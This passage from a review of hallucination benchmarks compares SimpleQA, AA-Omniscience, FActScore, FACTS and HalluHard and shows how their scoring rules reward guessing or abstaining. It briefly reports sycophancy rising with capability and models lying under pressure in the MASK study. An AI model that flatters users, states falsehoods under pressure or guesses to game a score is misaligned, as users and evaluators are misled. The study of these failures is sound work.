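For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. Among chat models, multiple-choice TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than did four of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate that score. This is the best evidence in the study that TruthfulQA mostly measured capability.

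The results for written answers are less clear. Among chat models, the truth score, which gives credit for "No comment", correlated only 0.33 with capability, with a rough 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.6 because there were just 26 models. The correlation rose to 0.73 when answers also had to be informative. Among base models, by contrast, the more capable ones gave truer but less informative answers, so part of their higher truth score may have come from saying less.

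Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucinations decrease "across the board" as capability rises, but their results do not fully support this. Their other hallucination test, HaluEval, tests whether models recognise hallucinations in supplied text, not whether they avoid producing their own. Among chat models, the correlation between HaluEval scores and capability ranged from 0.18 for question answering to 0.89 for dialogue. The question-answering part also has a severe wording problem, since the six-feature classifier in *Judging by the Cover* separated its true and hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.97.

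### Two measures of calibration

The calibration result depended on the measure. Here Ren and colleagues compared each measure with MMLU accuracy instead of the capabilities score. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error, with both measures reversed so that higher meant better.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and always has 90% confidence, while another gets 60% right and always has 60% confidence. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.24, entirely because it is more accurate.

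The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers at each confidence level. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend root-mean-square calibration error for comparing models. By that measure, more capable models of the time were not much better calibrated. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models on average, so training that improves a model's answers does not necessarily improve its calibration.

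### Showing that a test adds information

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, for instance by advertising a higher score on a benchmark where more capable models do better anyway. They argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models will not solve without special effort.

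Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse with capability. Among chat models, the correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy was −0.67. In the later MASK study of lying under pressure, Ren and colleagues found that highly capable models tended to be more than 70% accurate when asked neutrally, but none of the models in their main comparison was explicitly honest under pressure in more than 46% of cases. More capable models may therefore know more facts without reliably stating them.

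A low correlation with capability does not by itself make a test useful, since random scores would also have a low correlation. A stronger check is to remove the part of a test score that capability can predict and see whether the rest predicts anything of interest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to safety tests of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. It measures capability by combining MMLU scores with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

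The combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks. After adjusting for this score, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between task success and any of three safety scores. The largest remaining correlation was 0.23, but with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more. AgentHarm, a safety test that measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, did add information about resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The adjusted correlation between the two was 0.72. A hallucination test would pass a similar check if its scores could predict which of two equally capable models would give users fewer false answers.

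These checks need many models to be reliable. In the same study, the correlation between MMLU and one measure of how well models recognised safe behaviour was 0.85 across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20.

### Why correlated tests can measure different things

A high correlation across models does not show that two tests measure the same thing. Evans and colleagues make this point in reply to *Safetywashing*. They argue that a model needs both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation" to do well on TruthfulQA, and that developers can improve the second by training the base model further. If this training added 20 points to every model's score, the models would be more truthful, but their order, and therefore the rank correlation with capability, would not change. There is some evidence that this training raises scores, since base models score substantially lower on TruthfulQA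 than chat models with similar results on MMLU and other standard benchmarks.

The history of TruthfulQA is also a reason not to treat it as simply a capability test. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on its questions in 2021, but better a few years later. The relationship between size and score depended on how developers trained their models as well as on what the questions measured.

Test format may explain some of the correlation too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings on ethics and bias tests correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other, which supports Ren and colleagues. But among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The multiple-choice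 TruthfulQA has the same format as most of the 12 benchmarks behind the capabilities score, so part of its 0.81 correlation may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. Format probably doesn't explain all of it, because base models' written answers had a correlation of 0.75. Desai and colleagues caution that their method does not identify what caused the patterns they found.

The chat models in *Safetywashing* also varied widely in size, from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of a single model, Qwen 1.5. The largest would outscore the smallest on almost any test of knowledge. Two leading models differ much less in ability, so for someone choosing between them, differences in how developers trained them to handle uncertainty could matter more.

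## The view that hallucination needs its own tests, beginning with short factual questions

Other researchers think hallucination needs its own tests because the important thing is how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and accuracy cannot measure this. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had nearly the same accuracy, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors.

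In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test of that name, Artificial Analysis argues that an attempt that might be wrong is less useful for factual questions than for other tasks. Code that might not work is still useful because a programmer can run it and see, whereas an invented date looks just like a correct one.

One objection is that models can now look facts up. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that models with search tools get nearly perfect scores on their corrected version of SimpleQA. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reply in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs knowledge to search well and has to recognise when it needs to search. For example, a model that doesn't know that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence". This is a good reason to test models without tools, but those scores don't show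 how often a model with a search engine misleads its users.

### SimpleQA and the three-way grade

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. For example, one question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A paid annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second annotator answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

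A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions. After excluding grading errors and the annotator's own mistakes, Wei and colleagues found problems with 2.8% of the questions, and they estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole set. In one case, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

SimpleQA's main contribution was to grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, a scheme that later tests adapted. For example, the correct answer to the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because a false statement counts as an error even when hedged. A version of ChatGPT assigns the grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies,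 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grade on two.

The table gives results for four of the eight models tested. The hallucination rates are calculated from the other columns using AA-Omniscience's definition, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
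| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% | 8.2% |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n abstentions, it equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n). A wrong answer adds two to the denominator and an abstention adds one, so the F-score penalises errors more than abstentions.

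Adam Kalai pointed out to the team that the penalty is small enough to leave a loophole. Guessing instead of abstaining adds one to the F-score's denominator, and adds two to the numerator if the guess is right. A model that is more than 50% sure therefore always raises its expected F-score by answering. The threshold is lower for most models, because a guess helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right.

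To discourage guessing, Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention, and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, GPT-4o would score −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, although GPT-4o has the higher F-score.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

Haas and colleagues, at Google, found more faults in SimpleQA than the 3% estimate suggests, and cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Many questions came from the same web pages, so they kept one per page, which removed 1,231. Others were nearly identical, such as 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all the answers were dates and a quarter were people's names, so a model that was weak on dates would have scored badly overall. The team also dropped 809 questions, whatever their quality, because the websites behind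 them had restricted how AI developers use their pages.

From the remaining 1,218 questions, Haas and colleagues removed another 145, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. This is four times the original estimate of the error rate. The checks may have been stricter, but the order of the steps probably contributed too. When choosing between similar questions earlier, the team had preferred those that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with errors in the answer key often meet that condition, because models that give the correct answer are marked wrong, so selecting for difficulty can raise the share of faulty questions.

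SimpleQA's grader required numerical answers to match every significant figure, so it marked 8,333 wrong for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. SimpleQA Verified accepts any answer from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

Haas and colleagues also tested the grader by having it mark the same replies ten times at a high temperature, then reading the replies on which its marks varied most. One result was a new rule for replies that list several possible answers without choosing one. SimpleQA's instructions include such a reply, which lists three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, as an example of an incorrect answer. The new instructions classify almost the same reply as not attempted, so a reply can count as a hallucination under one version and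 an abstention under the other.

SimpleQA Verified still uses the F-score, so it has the same loophole. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right on about 54% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 attempted 95% and Claude Opus 4 only 36%. GPT-5 came second of 13 models with an F-score of 52.3%, while Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3%. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers to 16% of all questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 would have come fourth.

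### How AA-Omniscience writes and marks its questions

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, which includes that penalty in its main score. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields for their economic importance, whereas many SimpleQA questions resemble trivia.

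An automated system built on GPT-5 writes the questions from sources such as official documentation, then filters and revises them. It rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the first version had many possible answers. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than the subject. The team also tries each question on models from several companies and uses the results to keep the set difficult. Automation makes it easier to add topics or replace old questions, although people still review the output.

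The models work without search tools or supporting documents. The prompt's instructions are to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This makes the test fairer than one that penalises guessing without warning, but the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty, so a model that is 60% sure has to work out whether to answer.

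A grader model then assigns one of SimpleQA's three grades or a fourth, "partially correct". For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The team compared four possible graders with human marking and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed most closely with the human ones, but did not publish the rate of agreement.

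Some of the grader's instructions are hard to reconcile. They define an accurate answer with the wrong level of detail as partially correct, but they mark "1.5" as incorrect when the key is the software version "1.5.0". An answer of 100.2 million is correct when the key is 100 million, yet 28.1 million is only partially correct when the key is 28. The first inconsistency matters more for measuring hallucination, because an incorrect answer raises the hallucination rate and a partially correct one does not.

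The model used as the grader has also changed twice, the first time because the original was no longer available. Artificial Analysis says the second change, in August 2026, moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of that index at the time, so scores on the test itself could have moved by several points. Scores had also shifted slightly before then. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% at launch, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed it at 40.65% by March 2026. A new grader or a fresh run could explain the difference.

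### How the Omniscience Index combines accuracy and hallucination

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is right. A score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, or gave no right or wrong answers at all. Artificial Analysis now calls the index the Net Score.

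The index follows directly from the other two measures. Write A for accuracy and H for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The share of questions that the model does not get right is 1 − A, and a fraction H of those are wrong answers, so wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions. Subtracting them from the right answers gives

Omniscience Index = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

The formula is exact even when there are partially correct answers, because they are part of the hallucination rate's denominator.

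At launch, GPT-5 (high) had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered about 2,340 of the 6,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 3,660, it answered 81%, or about 2,965, wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 695. The formula gives 0.39 − 0.81 × 0.61 = −0.10, an index of about −10.

| Model at launch | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index from the formula |
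|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest published score, 4.8, and Grok 4's score appears as 0 in the table because of rounding. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) had the same accuracy but were about ten points apart on the index, entirely because of how they handled the questions they missed. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher on the index than GPT-5 (high) with less than half its accuracy. These results support the case for testing hallucination separately, and Jackson and colleagues add that a high score for general capability did not reliably predict a high index score.

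No model was best in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The overall ranking could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for medical questions.

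The index depends heavily on knowledge as well as hallucination. If GPT-5's hallucination rate stayed at 81%, each extra percentage point of accuracy would add 1.81 points to its index. Cutting the hallucination rate by one percentage point, with accuracy unchanged, would add only 0.61 points. A model that has learned more facts can therefore rank higher even if it guesses just as often when it lacks the answer.

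### Silence and the size of the penalty

A model that abstained on every question would have an index of zero and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say no real model behaved that way. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They also suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, so that a model answering everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0.

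Halving the penalty would give all four models in the table positive scores, putting them ahead of the silent model, which scores zero whatever the penalty. A model with low enough accuracy would still rank below the silent one. That ranking can be reasonable. If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a right one helps, the user would have been better off with no answers than with GPT-5's answers to these questions.

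The problem also affects the current Intelligence Index. A model that never answered would earn all 5 points for avoiding hallucination and none for AA-Omniscience accuracy. GPT-5 (high) would earn 4.85 points from the two parts combined, based on its launch figures.

The one-point penalty is also a choice. Wei and colleagues had said that anyone using such a score would have to set a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold, depending on how the model will be used. In the launch figures, Claude 4.1 Opus beats GPT-5 (high) with any penalty above about 0.16 points, so that result holds under most reasonable choices, but Claude 4.5 Haiku beats it only if the penalty is above about 0.83. A student who can easily check an answer might prefer GPT-5, while a pharmacist who can't might prefer Haiku.

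### Questions chosen because models fail them

The makers of all these tests choose hard questions, with good reason, since a question that every model answers correctly shows nothing about what models do when they don't know the answer. But this selection affects the results.

SimpleQA's annotators could use a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, and abstentions didn't count as wrong. The process therefore selected questions that these models answer falsely, not just questions they can't answer. This probably raises the hallucination rates measured for GPT-4 and similar models. Wei and colleagues checked for bias by testing Claude models, which also had low accuracy. That shows the questions are hard for other models too, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards questions on which OpenAI's models guess.

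SimpleQA Verified offers some evidence that question selection can change how models compare. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose hard questions. GPT-4o then scored significantly lower than on the original set, as did Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o4-mini scored significantly higher. The later Gemini models' scores barely changed, so the pattern is incomplete, but filtering questions with a model does seem able to lower the scores of that model and its close relatives.

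Jackson and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite bias in AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, so their wording may suit GPT-5 and related models. They propose using several models to write the questions in future. GPT-5 (high) still scored below zero, so any such advantage was not enough to give it a good result.

Scores depend heavily on which questions are selected. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and left out the 600 it had published. Most models' scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of easy questions rather than to any decline in the models. Even so, the leader had a Net Score of 67, far above the 4.8 that led at launch. The claim at launch that all but three models were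 more likely to hallucinate than answer correctly therefore applied to a particular set of difficult questions, as the announcement made clear.

None of these hallucination rates estimates how often people get false answers in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because its short-question test starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users. But the test keeps only the questions that remain challenging for models, so its results don't estimate that rate either.

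### Different models miss different questions

A model's hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions it did not answer correctly, and these differ from model to model. At launch, GPT-5's rate covered about 3,660 questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku's about 5,040. A more knowledgeable model tends to miss harder questions, and it may be more or less likely to answer these wrongly instead of declining to answer.

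Suppose two models face 1,000 questions. Both give the same plausible but wrong answers to 200 of them, and both abstain on another 400 because they recognise that they don't know. The larger model answers the remaining 400 correctly, while the smaller model abstains on them. If the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, the smaller model's rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, and the larger model's is 200 out of 600, or 33%. The larger model gave the same wrong answers but looks more prone to hallucinate because it knows more.

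The effect can also go the other way. If the smaller model had guessed wrongly on those 400 questions instead of abstaining, its rate would have been 60%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models missed. Reporting wrong answers as a share of all questions also helps, since it gives 20% for both models in the first case. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss this problem directly, but they warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

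A missed question also doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between two candidates, then answer separate questions about the two facts needed to decide. One version of Claude got both facts right for 76% of the items but chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors, while cases in which it knew neither fact made up at most 5.5%. Most AA-Omniscience questions require only a single fact, so failures to combine facts are probably less common there. Still, its hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, which is not quite the same as how often it does so when it doesn't know the answer.

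Every question in these tests has one short answer. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will also write accurate long ones, which can contain dozens of separate claims.

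## Testing long answers, answers from documents and conversations

A model either answers a short question or abstains, but in a biography or a legal summary it faces that choice dozens of times and can mix invented details with true ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by three early chatbots and found that, for all three, the later parts contained more errors than the openings. They suggest that this is because biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

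Models may also abstain less in long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models abstained substantially more on short questions about obscure or non-existent artworks, papers and places than in long answers about law, medicine and research. The topics differed too, so length may not be the only cause.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

FActScore is the share of claims in a text that a chosen source supports. Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

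> Elspeth Rowan was a Scottish botanist born in 1902. She studied in Glasgow and taught in Edinburgh for thirty years. She discovered two species of moss, won a gold medal in 1950 and died in 1971.

The first step is to split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The second is to compare each statement with the source, which in this example is an encyclopedia page that is also invented.

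| Claim | Encyclopedia page | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan was Scottish | Agrees | Yes |
| Rowan was a botanist | Agrees | Yes |
| Rowan was born in 1902 | Agrees | Yes |
| Rowan studied in Glasgow | Agrees | Yes |
| Rowan taught in Edinburgh | Agrees | Yes |
| Rowan taught there for thirty years | Gives twenty years | No |
| Rowan discovered two species of moss | Gives one species | No |
| Rowan won a gold medal | Doesn't mention a medal | No |
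| Rowan won the medal in 1950 | Doesn't mention a medal | No |
| Rowan died in 1971 | Agrees | Yes |

The page supports six of the ten claims, so the score is 60%. Marking whole sentences would give 33%, because only the first sentence is free of errors. Min and colleagues score claims separately because they found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A model's overall score is its average across all biographies, excluding any it declines to write.

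The score depends on how the text is split. The invented medal counts as two errors here, one for the prize and one for the year. If the splitter combined them into one claim, the score would be six out of nine, or 67%.

The method assumes that support is never debatable, that every claim matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. The second assumption is the hardest to defend, since getting the year of Rowan's medal wrong would lower the score as much as getting his profession wrong.

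The original study tested each chatbot on biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split the biographies into claims, and other freelancers checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least often.

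A claim that fails the check isn't necessarily false. More than half of PerplexityAI's failed claims were irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied unrelated search results. Min and colleagues also examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven could be judged unsupported only by reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention the subject, such as an actor's donations to charity. Five were matters of opinion, and in three cases the annotator had made a mistake.

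### Why shorter answers score higher

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that the source supports, but not recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model includes. If the model had stopped after the first sentence of Rowan's biography, it would have scored 100% instead of 60%, but the reader would have missed three correct facts about where she studied, where she taught and when she died.

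Declining to write a biography can also raise a model's score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time, and its 58.3% covers only the biographies it wrote. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT, which almost never declined, would stay at about 42%, shrinking ChatGPT's lead from 16 points to 8. Declining may have been the right choice for obscure people, so neither way of counting is clearly correct.

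Later models make few errors on FActScore. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports an error rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking without web access, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports 1.0% with web access. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, the model's error rates were below 1.5% even without web access. Rates this low make it hard to distinguish leading models, and they don't measure how much the models left out.

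### Answers from a supplied document

One remedy is to check whether an answer also contains what the user asked for. Parts of the FACTS suite do this. Google DeepMind (2025) launched the suite in December 2025 with Kaggle, a data-science platform that runs the evaluations. The suite has four parts:

- Grounding asks for long answers based on a supplied document.
- Multimodal asks questions about images.
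- Parametric asks short factual questions and allows no tools.
- Search asks harder factual questions and gives every model the same search engine.

The overall score is the average accuracy across the four.

The Grounding prompts come from an earlier version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only the document. One prompt, for instance, supplies a study of pregnancy in women over 40 and asks for a summary of three kinds of complications. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant documents still often contradict them or add things the documents don't support.

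Two grader models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge whether the document supports each answer. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, which penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims passes about 82% of the time, and one with 35 claims about 49%.

The graders also reject answers that avoid the request, so that models can't raise their scores by saying little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the document but gets no credit because it gives no specific reasons.

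In the Multimodal part, annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark some as essential. An answer has to cover the essential facts without contradicting anything. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%) but also contradicted something more often (42.7% against 35.3%), so their final scores were similar.

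The launch results for six of the 15 models were as follows.

| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
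| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 69.9% | 41.0% | 30.7% | 60.0% |

Models' scores on short questions poorly predicted their scores on documents. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 26 points on Parametric but lost to it by 34 on Grounding. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two parts is only about 0.28, and with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero.

By March 2026, newer models led the suite. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first on Grounding (76.17%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the highest average in the newsletter, at 67.71%. That is slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's average at launch, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

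### Conversations with checked citations

HalluHard tests models in three-round conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice. The model being tested is prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

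The citations make long answers easier to check. For the three subjects other than coding, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. A grader model searches for the cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and compares it with the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In one example, the SimpleQA paper is cited for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA required answers that would not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

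SAFE, an earlier automated grader for long answers, reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is deeper in the document.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist, such as the function `pandas.read_jsonl`. A single invented item fails the whole answer.

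Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims reduces the advantage of writing less. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only safe claims still scores higher. If they sampled five claims from Rowan's full biography, 60% would pass on average, compared with all of the claims in the biography's first sentence.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025.

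| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

In these rates, a true statement with a wrong page number in its citation counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that the source supports only in part. The average also mixes shares of claims with shares of whole coding answers. The 60% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was wrong.

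Web search lowered both averages, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Claude on coding. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the cited source didn't exist as described. With search, that share fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates leaves the share of claims that cited a real source but misreported it. This fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude, but only from about 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Search therefore helped GPT-5.2-thinking cite real sources more often, but not report them more accurately.

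Fan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results.

More reasoning before answering did not consistently lower hallucination rates. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell again to 25.7% at the high setting. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

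### Errors that carry into later answers

Hallucination rates in law, medicine and research rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models building on their own mistakes, because each new prompt includes the whole conversation. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 20% of its incorrect first-round references in later rounds (34 of 166), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4% (10 of 256).

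These repetitions show that some errors carry over, but not how much of the increase they explain. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The coding results suggest that the questions matter, since hallucination rates fell as the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking the same follow-up question after a corrected version of the first answer. HalluHard doesn't include that comparison. Its follow-up questions also depend on the earlier answers, so different models get different questions after the first round.

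### How often the graders are wrong

Grading a long answer is harder than checking a short one against an answer key. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took around ten hours. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The HalluHard grader matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, an annotator agreed with the HalluHard grader on 86%.

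Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The grader rejected one reference because the citation ended at page 644 and the article at page 645. In another case it was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the annotator said was not in the cited ruling. If all such errors went in the same direction, they could move a model's hallucination rate by about 12 points. But the same grader marks every model, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the rates.

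People can also be unsure of the facts. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* (2026) by asking models for a biography of himself. He knew that his doctorate was from 2008, not 2007 or 2009, and that he had never won the awards that some models gave him. Of the 33 models in his results table, 13 made no factual errors, while Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten.

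These error counts favor short answers even more directly than FActScore does. The shortest biography, from gpt-5-nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had the most. The test is also too small to rank models, because it uses one prompt about one person.

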